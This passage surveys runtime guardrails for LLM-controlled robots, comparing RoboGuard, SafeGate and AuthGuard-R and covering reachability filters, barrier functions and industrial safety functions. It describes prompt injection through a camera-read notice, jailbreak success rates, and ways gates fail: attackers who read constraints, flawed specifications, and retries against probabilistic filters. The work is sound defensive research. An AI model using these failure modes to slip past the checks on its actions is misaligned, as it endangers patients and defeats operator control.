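Three published designs get their policies in different ways. In RoboGuard, a language model writes the policy from a few general rules and a map. In SafeGate, a language model looks for hazards in a command and matches them to conditions that people wrote beforehand. In AuthGuard-R, by Chepuri and Srivastava, the operator approves a structured mission and signs it cryptographically. RoboGuard and SafeGate check safety, so neither is built to stop a safe trip to the wrong station. AuthGuard-R checks whether an action is authorized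 and relies on a separate gate for safety.

### Safety rules written for the current scene

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, built for planners that control a robot through a fixed set of functions, such as one that drives to a named place. Before the robot starts work, a designer gives RoboGuard a description of those functions and some safety rules in plain English. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas.

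No program can compare a plan with rules as general as these, so a second language model translates them for the place where the robot is. This model reads the rules and the robot's map, which lists regions, objects and the connections between them. It never receives the user's instruction, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner does not reach it. The model reasons step by step about each rule and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. If the map shows a construction area, it may write

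$$G(\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{construction area})),$$

where $G$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". To keep the robot from blocking a doorway, it may write

$$G(\text{goto}(\text{doorway}) \rightarrow F(\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{doorway}))),$$

where $F$ means "eventually". Whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must later go somewhere else.

The second stage uses no language model. A program joins the constraints into one formula, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, and converts it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as it reads each action in the plan. The doorway rule needs two states. Going to the doorway puts the automaton in a "blocking" state, and going anywhere else returns it to a "clear" state. A plan that ends in the clear state passes. Breaking a "never" rule puts the automaton in a state it cannot leave, so the final state is enough to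 judge the whole plan. If the plan fails, RoboGuard discards it and returns the safety specification instead.

RoboGuard's shield blocks the user's words but lets errors in the map through. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures. RoboGuard also writes no constraint for a hazard missing from the map. In one example, the planner was told to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Only after the robot had found the person did RoboGuard write a constraint against approaching them. The constraint worked because the mapping software recognised the person in time.

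### Hazards matched to prepared conditions

SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, starts checking a command before the robot has a plan. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, the robot's capabilities and any known information about the person the robot is serving. It looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at three levels: the task itself, the environment and the person. Consequential hazards come from actions that go smoothly but leave a danger behind, such as an object that someone could trip over. The model lists each hazard with its severity and whether anything can prevent it, along with any important facts that are missing.

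The next stage matches each hazard to a template from a library. People wrote the templates, drawing on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. A fixed rule then makes the decision by taking the first of these lines that applies:

1. Reject if nothing can prevent a severe hazard, as with an order to throw a knife at someone.
2. Defer if it is unclear whether anything can prevent a severe hazard.
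3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure about a hazard of critical severity.
6. Otherwise, authorise.

Deferring usually means asking the user a question. If a hazard has no template, the user's answer is not enough, and somebody has to write a template first.

For an authorised command, SafeGate compiles the matching templates into a run-time contract with invariants that must always hold, guards that must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions that halt the robot immediately. Once the planner has produced a plan, a verifier steps through it symbolically and checks every state against the contract. A monitor repeats the checks while the robot works, and after a halt it blocks every further action.

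This design has two weak points against an attacker. SafeGate's language model reads the command, so hostile text in the command can target the model directly, which RoboGuard's shield is meant to prevent. The last line also authorises the command by default. If the model fails to identify a hazard, none of the first five lines applies, and the contract contains no condition to catch the hazard later. SafeGate would probably not catch the notice about Station 103, because the notice arrives through the camera after SafeGate has approved the operator's command, and driving to another station breaks no hazard condition.

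### A mission the operator signs

In AuthGuard-R, the planner can suggest any action but cannot authorise it. A compiler first turns the operator's request into a list of fields. It may use a language model for this, but the fields have no effect until the operator confirms them. A request to "bring the package to the office" goes back for clarification until it identifies one package and one office. Software then signs the fields with the operator's private key, so any later change invalidates the signature.

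For the hospital delivery, the mission names the robot, the package, both ends of the trip, the permitted region and sensors, and the deadline. The planner reads the notice and proposes Station 103. A program called a normaliser converts its proposal into the same format as the mission, rejecting any field that is missing or ambiguous instead of guessing. The comparison at, say, 14:10 looks like this:

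| Field | Signed mission | Planner's proposal | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | This robot | This robot | Yes |
| Package | The medicine from Pharmacy Desk A | The same package | Yes |
| Destination | Nurse Station 101 | Nurse Station 103 | No |
| Region | Public corridor | Public corridor | Yes |
| Sensors | Obstacle sensors | Obstacle sensors | Yes |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Yes |

The gate checks the signature and the deadline, then whether the mission is still active and whether it belongs to this robot. Next, it checks whether the action is in $\Pi_M(s,t)$, the set of actions the mission permits in the current state at the current time. Every field must match, so the gate rejects an action that has only the destination wrong. The robot can then stop and ask. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new version of the mission with Station 103 as its destination,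 and the gate accepts the action it had rejected.

Each value also carries a provenance label that records its source: an operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, the camera, a microphone, a retrieved document, the robot's memory or the model. The policy lists which sources may set each field. For example, text from the camera may be used to describe the corridor but not to set a destination, and a trusted position estimate may be used to update the robot's location but not to grant permission to record video. The label does not establish that a value is correct, because even a trusted sensor can be wrong.

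The destination check hardly needs the labels, because Station 103 fails a comparison with the signed mission. The labels matter more for conditions that change during a job. If a mission lets the robot return to base when its battery is low, the battery reading has to come from the robot's own sensor, not from text on a sign. Keeping the labels accurate may be difficult in practice, because once text from several sources has entered one prompt, the planner's answer doesn't reliably show which source a value came from. Chepuri and Srivastava avoided this problem in their experiments by having the test program assign the labels. A working robot would have to pass the labels along a path that bypasses the planner, and should probably treat any value it cannot trace as coming from the model.

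Riskier actions need more approvals. A trip along a public corridor may need one operator's approval, while entering a restricted area may need both an operator's and a supervisor's. Disabling an interlock may need several people to sign off. Each approval applies to one version of one mission, so permission to enter one restricted room does not cover any other.

The safety gate makes its own decision. If $G_A$ is the authorisation decision and $G_S$ the safety decision, then

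$$\text{Execute}(s,a,t) = G_A(s,a,t) \wedge G_S(s,a),$$

so an action runs only if both gates accept it. The authorisation gate would still allow the trip to Station 101 if a patient stepped in front of the robot, and the safety gate has to stop it. RoboGuard could serve as the safety gate, a combination that Chepuri and Srivastava plan to test. Both gates judge separate actions, which leaves continuous control of speed and distance to interlocks below them.

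### What the guarantees prove

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second stage returns a plan that satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. The proof requires each plan to correspond to exactly one logical formula. A short list of function calls can meet this requirement, but it would be harder to meet for a planner that writes free-form code. The theorem does not establish that $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ captures what the designer meant by "do not harm anyone". If the language model fails to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon, the robot may fetch one for an attacker while still satisfying $\phi_{\text{safe}}$.

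SafeGate offers a more limited assurance. Its decision rule always gives the same answer for the same list of hazards, and its verifier checks the plan against every condition in the contract, but both depend on the first language model having found the hazards.

The main theorem for AuthGuard-R considers an attacker who controls the planner and all the untrusted inputs. The attacker may even obtain valid signatures on any number of missions of their own choosing. They succeed if the gate accepts an action under a mission that nobody signed, or an action that a signed mission does not permit. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that

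$$P(\text{bypass}) \le P(\text{forged signature}) + P(\text{hash collision}).$$

The software signs a hash of the mission, which is a short digest, instead of the full text. If nobody signed the mission, the attacker must have forged a signature or found two missions with the same digest. If someone signed the mission but it does not permit the action, the membership check rejects the action, because the theorem assumes that the policy checker works correctly.

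The bound says little about a real robot unless the action parser and the state estimate are correct too. A parser bug could turn two different tool calls into the same normalised action. The positioning system could report Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, and the gate would then approve a delivery to the wrong room with every signature in order. Allowing for these failures gives a more practical bound:

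$$P(\text{wrong action runs}) \le P_{\text{forgery}} + P_{\text{collision}} + P_{\text{checker}} + P_{\text{parser}} + P_{\text{state}}.$$

The first two terms should be tiny if the cryptography is sound, but the published experiments do not measure the other three. If the positioning system confuses two rooms once in 10,000 deliveries, the bound cannot fall below one in 10,000. The bound also does not cover an operator who confirms the wrong destination, because the gate then correctly enforces a mistaken mission. The theorem does not cover an attacker who can send commands to the motors downstream of the gate.

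### Attacks stopped in the makers' own tests

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. They wrote ten versions of a request for each behaviour and ran them in three kinds of simulated environment, giving 210 trials per attack. Prompts from RoboPAIR produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it.

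The rate increased when RoboPAIR could adapt to the guarded robot. It was 2.5% when the attacker learned only whether RoboGuard had accepted each plan, 2.9% when it also saw the map, 3.8% when it saw the constraints, and 5.2% when it saw both. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but the rate was higher each time the attacker was given more information. RoboPAIR also had only five rounds to find a working prompt, and an attacker with more rounds might do better.

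In tests on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. Treating the 35 trials as independent gives an upper confidence bound of 8.2% on the attack's success rate with RoboGuard. This bound is optimistic because the trials used five wordings of each of seven behaviours.

AuthGuard-R's result looks cleaner. It rejected all 109 unauthorised actions from 240 attack trials, although the 2.7% upper bound holds only if those actions were independent. With fixed attack templates, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 18% of the attacks and Qwen2.5 7B followed 83%. The templates made Claude swap the approved object for another in all ten trials of that attack, but never made it change the destination. An adaptive attacker made it change the destination in one of ten trials. A hospital that tested only destination changes with fixed templates could have concluded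 that a planner using Claude did not need a gate.

Chepuri and Srivastava also built eleven unauthorised actions by hand, including reusing a completed mission and reusing another robot's mission. They chose physically safe actions, so the safety gate alone accepted all eleven. Adding the authorisation gate blocked them all. These tests used symbolic actions, and the gate has not yet run in a full simulator or a ROS 2 control loop.

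To test SafeGate, Obi and colleagues wrote 230 commands, of which 83 were safe, 100 unsafe and 47 ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, SELP (a planner that derives constraints from the user's command) and two language models that judged the commands directly.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |
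| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

SafeGate was clearly the best in this comparison. Its result of zero in 100 gives an upper bound of 3.0%, which applies to unsafe or defective commands but not to attacks designed to fool it. The benchmark covered only the stages up to the decision. Obi and colleagues tried the contract and the monitor on a real robot but report only qualitative results. SafeGate deferred 9.2% of all commands. The right response to an ambiguous command was to ask, but SafeGate deferred only 28.3% of these and decided the rest without consulting anyone.

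### Errors in the specification

RoboGuard's score of 39% in that comparison is far higher than the 2.3% in its own tests. Two other groups have since tested it. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) used both the original harmful requests and longer instructions, most of which mixed a harmful step with legitimate work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five jailbreak methods on 300 unsafe household instructions in a simulator.

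| Test of RoboGuard | Instructions | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues | RoboPAIR attacks | 2.3% |
| Taheri and colleagues | RoboPAIR attacks on the same behaviours | 5.7% |
| Taheri and colleagues | The same, with the attacker seeing RoboGuard's internals | 10.0% |
| Taheri and colleagues | Long, mostly mixed instructions | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Jailbroken household instructions | 23.9% |
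| Obi and colleagues | Unsafe commands without an attack | 39.0% |

The first two rows are compatible. The 5.7% is 4 cases in 70, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 1.6% to 14%. The last two rows cover quite different hazards. The household instructions include fire, electric shock and poisoning, and the unsafe commands include hazards that depend on facts missing from the command. Three short rules written for a robot that drives around and looks at things could easily fail to cover these hazards.

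The household result is also hard to interpret, because RoboGuard's interventions can explain only part of the reduction in hazards. Without a gate, 47.7% of attacks ended in the intended hazard. With RoboGuard, the rate was 24 percentage points lower, or about half. But RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the attacks, so its interventions can account for at most 18 of those points. With about 1,500 attack episodes, chance is unlikely to explain the other 6, so the guarded and unguarded runs probably differed in some other way. Any total that credits the gate with the full reduction would overstate its effect.

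An experiment by Ravichandran and colleagues shows how much RoboGuard depends on the quality of its constraints. In a set of office environments, RoboGuard let through 4.3% of attacks. The rate rose to 12.8% when they removed the language model's step-by-step reasoning, and to 25.7% when they also made the model's answers more random. With the reasoning in place, more randomness made no difference. The automaton was the same throughout, so the extra failures must have come from worse constraints.

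Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard in their tests to a wrong specification. One instruction would have left an oven running with its door open. The language model wrote a constraint against switching the oven off instead of one against switching it on. The automaton applied that constraint correctly and therefore approved a plan that created a fire hazard. Another instruction moved a carbon monoxide detector away from its power outlet. The constraints forbade switching the detector off but not unplugging it, and one required the robot to put the detector on the closet shelf, which was the attacker's goal. The language model should never have seen the instruction, so this constraint may mean that the re-test connected RoboGuard differently from the original.

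People make such errors too. In an early test of AuthGuard-R, the mission allowed the robot to return to base. Chepuri and Srivastava had meant to allow this only when a trusted reading showed a low battery, but they left that condition out of the mission. When an attack led the planner to propose returning to base, the gate accepted the action because the policy as written allowed it. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. On a hospital ward, the same omission could let a false message send the medicine back to the pharmacy.

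The 109 rejections are not evidence about this kind of failure, because the encoded policy decides which actions count as unauthorised. If the early acceptance had counted as a failure, the result would be one failure in 110, with an upper bound of about 4.3%. To measure specification errors separately, a deployer needs an independent record of what operators meant. The deployer could have someone compare signed missions with the original requests, preferably someone who helped write neither. If 300 randomly chosen missions contained no mismatch, the error rate for ordinary requests would be below 1% at 95% confidence. That bound might not hold under attack, because an attacker would look for the unusual mission with a missing condition.

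### The same checks in software agents

Software agents have a similar problem when they cancel bookings or change medical records. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied symbolic guardrails, which enforce rules with ordinary program code instead of a model's judgement. They analysed the policies of an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. The hospital robot's package, destination and deadline are just as easy to check.

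The other requirements called for judgement because they concerned tone, made-up information or the order of steps in a procedure, or contained phrases such as "unless the user explicitly asks". The medical assistant had the lowest share of enforceable requirements, at 34 of 57, although language models had written its policy for the study. A hospital's instruction to avoid disturbing resting patients would also be hard to encode. The hospital could replace it with a narrower rule, such as no entry to certain rooms at night, and accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong.

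When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. With guardrails the rate was zero, because the code blocks every call that breaks a rule. This result, like AuthGuard-R's 109 rejections, applies only to the encoded rules. The guardrails did not reduce task success in any of the tests, and the in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason helps the agent find a permitted alternative.

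That explanation can also help an attacker. RoboGuard failed more often when the attacker could read its constraints than when the attacker learned only whether a plan had passed. A robot's designer therefore has to decide how much of the explanation to give the planner, because anyone nearby may be able to make the planner repeat it.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both specification errors and recovery after a refusal. A language model drafts the specifications from a written policy. People then check the policy clause by clause to make sure that at least one specification covers each enforceable rule about actions that change something. The agent must produce a plan before it acts, and a program tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the specifications. A monitor then checks each call as it happens. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the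 plan to see what else it can do. Over 207 tasks with four models, the agents never broke a specification, whereas the best earlier method complied at most 93% of the time.

A robot could use the same human review for rules that stay fixed, such as which rooms are off limits. RoboGuard's constraints are harder to review because they change with the map, and a person can't check a new set every time a visitor enters the corridor. Software agents can also establish the current state more easily. An agent can look up whether a flight has left in an airline's database, while a robot has to estimate its position from sensors that may be faulty or under attack.

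Robots seem to need enforcement just as much as software agents do. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes tests with a drone and a ground rover in a live simulation. The enforced gate stopped all eight injected faults (interval for the stop rate: 68% to 100%), while three versions without it stopped none. Six of the eight faulty steps made a robot move. When a coordinate was corrupt, a planner without enforcement guessed a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there.

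### Legitimate actions refused

RoboGuard accepted all ten safe tasks in its own tests, but that result is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 26%, close to the 25.3% that Obi and colleagues found on their safe commands. The ten indoor tasks were also easy in one respect, because none required the robot to approach a person. In Ravichandran and colleagues' published examples, the language model turned "do not harm anyone" into a ban on entering any region with a person in it, which would prevent a robot from delivering medicine to a nurse.

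SafeGate blocked 6 of 83 safe commands, four of them by asking a question. If a hospital's robots made 200 deliveries a day, the same rate would interrupt about 14 of them. AuthGuard-R accepted all seven legitimate actions in its tests, but seven is too few to rule out a false rejection rate as high as 35%.

Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that their gate accepts every action that satisfies a valid mission and has the required approvals. False rejections should therefore come mainly from missions that are too narrow. If cleaners close the only corridor that the mission permits, the robot has to stop and wait for a new signature. The operator can avoid this by signing a mission that permits two corridors from the start, but each extra permission also increases what an attacker could make the robot do.

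Refusing a whole instruction because of one bad step also wastes work. Taheri and colleagues tested RoboGuard on instructions that mostly mixed legitimate and illegitimate parts. It handled only 16.5% correctly, because it accepts or rejects each plan as a whole. Their system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts and plans only the legitimate ones. It handled 83.5% correctly, let no attack through in 97 instructions and refused none of 40 safe ones. The attack result puts an upper bound of about 3% on the rate at which attacks get through.

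An attacker may also try to make the gate refuse actions in order to stop the robot. A notice that cannot redirect the robot may still make the planner propose one forbidden action after another, so that the gate keeps refusing and the medicine is left in the corridor. The proofs for AuthGuard-R do not cover attacks that only stop or delay the robot.

### Delay and failure of the gate

The time a gate takes depends mostly on whether it calls a language model. Wang and colleagues found that purely rule-based designs added essentially no delay, while gates that used general language models were the slowest. RoboGuard makes one model query per check, using about 4,300 tokens. If the query takes two seconds and the robot keeps moving at one metre per second, the robot travels two metres before the decision arrives. The robot therefore has to wait for the decision, or the gate has to check the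 next action while the robot finishes an approved one.

AuthGuard-R should be much faster, since most of its checks are simple comparisons and it can verify the signature once per mission. Chepuri and Srivastava give a formula for the delay but no measurements. The nearest published figure is for the Open Agent Passport, a gate for software agents that also checks actions against fixed policies and signs its records. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a median delay of 53 milliseconds for it. A robot at the same speed would move about five centimetres in that time. For a moving robot, the delay of the slowest 1% of decisions matters more than the median delay. When an action needs a supervisor's approval, waiting for it will probably take longer than all the computation.

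A gate can also crash or lose its connection. AuthGuard-R then rejects ordinary actions, and the controller must never fall back on the planner's raw output. Chepuri and Srivastava would start the gate as a required part of the path to the motors, so that no planned action can run without it. They would also authorise a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Each would have its own narrow conditions, because an attacker can fake an emergency.

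## Motion limits and safety interlocks below the model

Software and hardware below the planner have to control the robot's speed when a patient steps out of a doorway halfway to Station 101, because the gate that approved the trip does not. The simplest such control is a speed cap. If the motor controller cuts every forward speed above 0.3 metres per second to 0.3, nobody needs to estimate how often the planner commands a higher speed. The cap works the same way whether the command came from an operator, a model error or an attacker.

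### A bound that holds for any planner

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a filter can promise this in general. They let the planner be an adversary that knows the true state of the robot and everything the filter has computed. Before each step, the filter calculates a set of permitted commands. The planner's command runs if it is in the set, and otherwise a fallback such as braking takes over. Let $\alpha_t$ bound the probability that the set at step $t$ contains an unsafe command, and let $\eta$ bound the probability that the fallback and the other design assumptions fail. Then

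$$P(\text{safety violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t + \eta.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the planner, so it would stay the same if a deployer replaced the planner or an attacker took it over. However, at ten steps a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, so keeping the sum below one in a thousand over that hour requires an average $\alpha_t$ of about three in 100 million, which is hard to achieve. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the set deterministically, which leaves errors in estimating the robot's state as the only statistical risk in the sum.

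A filter that tests each command separately lacks this guarantee, because its chance of error accumulates over repeated tries. If it wrongly admits 5% of unsafe commands, independently each time, a planner that keeps proposing unsafe commands has a 40% chance of getting one through within ten tries. Language models normally retry after a refusal, so this can happen without an attacker.

### Predicting every place the robot could reach

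A speed cap ignores obstacles. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, take them into account by calculating all the states that a plan could lead to. Their planner, GPT-4o, proposes a few steps of forward speed and turning rate. The filter starts with a small region around the robot's estimated position and moves the whole region forward one step at a time:

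$$\hat{\mathcal R}_{j+1} = M_j(\hat{\mathcal R}_j,u_j) \oplus \mathcal W \oplus \mathcal Z_L \oplus \mathcal Z_\epsilon .$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal R}_j$ is the region at step $j$, $u_j$ is the command, and $M_j$ is a local linear model fitted to recordings of the robot's past movements. The symbol $\oplus$ means that one region is enlarged by another. The three enlargements allow for random disturbances, errors in the linear model, and gaps between the recorded movements. The resulting region should contain every place the robot could be, along with some places it could not.

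The filter then tests whether any of these regions overlaps an obstacle. If one does, the filter adjusts the commands step by step in the direction that separates the two. If it finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The safety proof works by induction. The robot starts where it can brake safely, and it adopts a new plan only if that plan also ends in a safe stop. The proof doesn't assume the planner is benign, so it also covers a hijacked planner.

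It does make assumptions about the robot and its surroundings:

- The recorded data must cover the robot's possible states and commands closely enough, and the robot must behave in service as it did during recording. Hafez and colleagues recorded 600 steps in an empty environment. A heavy load or a wet floor could change how the robot brakes.
- Obstacles must stay still. Hafez and colleagues point to extensions for moving ones, but a patient in a corridor falls outside the theorem as proved.
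- The robot must sense all obstacles instantly. With limited sensing, the designer can calculate a minimum detection distance from the robot's top speed and braking distance.
- The robot must be able to stop and remain stationary safely for as long as necessary.

Hafez and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated TurtleBot3 and a small physical car. With the filter, the TurtleBot3 had no collisions in any listed condition. Checks took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. The filter let the robot come within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, whereas a comparison method that looked only one step ahead needed 0.5 metres and still had collisions in some cases. Hafez and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so we cannot calculate an upper confidence bound on the collision rate.

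The sensing assumption matters most under attack. If falsified range readings make an occupied corridor look exactly like an empty one, the filter has to treat the two alike. More generally, Wan and colleagues prove that if a filter must allow useful motion with probability $1-\beta$, its risk of permitting an unsafe command is at least $1-\beta-\delta$. Here $\delta$ measures how well the filter's information distinguishes two situations that need different decisions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). When the readings are indistinguishable ($\delta = 0$), a filter that lets the robot drive down an empty corridor 90% of the time will also let it drive at a person 90% of the time. More computation cannot fix this, but a separate sensor that the attacker has not reached can.

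### Braking early enough

A control barrier function avoids calculating whole regions. It is a number $h$, computed from the state of the robot and its surroundings, that is positive when the robot has room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin can shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never passes zero. Among the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one closest to what the planner asked for.

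Take a robot that drives straight towards a stationary person at speed $v$ and can brake at up to $a$. It should stop at least $c$ metres away. Stopping takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, so with the person $d$ metres away the spare room is

$$h = d - c - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration $u$:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right).$$

Let $v$ be 1 metre per second, $a$ 1 metre per second squared, $c$ half a metre and $\gamma$ 1 per second. With the person 3 metres away, $h$ is 2 metres and the robot may accelerate. At the same speed with the person 1.5 metres away, $h$ is 0.5 metres and the robot must brake at half strength or harder. At 1 metre, $h$ is zero and only full braking satisfies the condition. The robot then travels half a metre before stopping, which leaves half a metre between it and the person. If the person is walking towards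 the robot at 1 metre per second, the two collide before it stops, because the formula does not include the person's speed. A designer can add that speed if the robot can measure it.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Whereas a filter alters individual commands, the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, can transfer control entirely to another controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller that typically halts the machine, and a monitor that decides which of the two controllers is in control. In the hospital, the planner and its navigation software would be the untrusted controller, and a short program that brakes in a straight line could be the safe one.

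The safe controller does not need to be able to deliver medicine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, because engineers then need to verify only the small safe controller and the switch. The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover, and it can use a fast reachability calculation to decide when to act.

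Filtering and switching have different drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters can make a robot chatter, meaning that its commands flip rapidly back and forth. Switching lets the untrusted controller run only in a region of states from which engineers have shown that the safe controller can recover. If that region is small, the safe controller will take over often and the robot will get little done. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by preparing several safe controllers and choosing between them according to the situation.

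### Filters on vision-language-action models

Barrier functions suit vision-language-action models because these models output motion directly, without a named destination that a gate could check. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter, AEGIS, to a robot arm. A separate vision-language model uses the task and a camera image to identify the object that the arm is most likely to hit. The system encloses the object and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids, and the filter keeps the ellipsoids apart.

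Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter raised the collision-avoidance rate from 18.7% to 77.9% when the model controlled only the hand's position, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when the model also controlled rotation. The remaining collisions are consistent with the proof. Hu and colleagues attribute most of them to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong object or underestimating its size, and some involved parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

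Later filters cover more of the arm. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, use depth sensors to map all the occupied space around the robot, and they protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They re-tested AEGIS under their own rules with the same base model:

| Filter | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
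| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, so the two safely completed about the same number of tasks. Much of VLPSA's advantage came from covering the held object, and without that its avoidance rate fell to 76.7%. The remaining collisions involved obstacles the sensors never detected, objects that slipped in the gripper and quirks of the simulator. Wilkinson and colleagues also describe a limit on the obstacle speeds the system can handle. On their physical robot, the safety map updates 40 times a second, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 5 centimetres between updates. An obstacle can also approach too fast for the arm to avoid within its speed limits.

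*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that tracks a moving object and protects the gripper, wrist and forearm. In simulation, the filter cut the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3% across six patterns of motion. A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. With so small a sample, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the filtered rate runs from 4% to 46%. When the filter cannot find a safe command, it runs the original one. This may be acceptable in an experiment, but it removes the bound when it is needed. A Simplex design would switch to a fallback instead. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) also handles moving obstacles by updating its constraints at every control step, and reports up to 43% fewer collisions than earlier filters.

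These tests used error-prone models, not hostile input, which matters because the filters still take some information from the layers above them. In AEGIS, a language model reads the instruction and decides which object to avoid. VLPSA uses the task description to identify the object the arm must pick up, then erases that object from its map so that the arm can touch it. An attacker who can change the task may therefore be able to change what the filter protects. Wan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that their set of permitted commands does not depend on anything the planner supplies at that step.

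Filtering can also make the model above it less reliable. Hu and colleagues saw the filter push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, after which the model sometimes behaved erratically and failed the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training on more varied demonstrations.

### Safety-rated functions

Research filters usually run on ordinary computers, which can crash. Industrial machines have more basic functions that run on dedicated safety hardware and need no information about the task.

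| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halts the machine when a person presses a button |
| Safe torque off | Cuts the power that lets a motor produce torque |
| Safely limited speed | Monitors the actual speed and triggers a stop if it passes a limit |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows or stops the machine as a person gets closer |

Safe torque off does not brake the robot by itself, so a moving robot coasts, and a raised arm can drop unless a mechanical brake holds it.

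Separation monitoring uses much the same arithmetic as the barrier function but also allows for the person's movement. In simplified form, the robot must start to stop when the distance falls to

$$S = v_h(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C,$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ and $d_s$ are the robot's stopping time and distance, and $C$ allows for measurement error. Machinery engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the braking strength from the earlier example and 10 centimetres for error, a robot at 1 metre per second needs 2.7 metres. That would keep it from passing anyone in most hospital corridors. At 0.3 metres per second it needs about 1 metre.

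### Performance levels and failures per hour

A safety function can fail. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often this happens, in five performance levels from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, according to the safety component maker IDEC, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the ranges in a table. IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead.

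| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | None |
| b | $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3 |

A dangerous failure means that the safety function would not work if someone needed it. It causes an accident only if someone needs the function before the fault is noticed. The upper limit for level d is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous running, so twenty hospital robots running day and night could still have one roughly every six years. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, reports that the 2023 edition of the standard renames this hourly figure from a probability to an average frequency, without any technical change.

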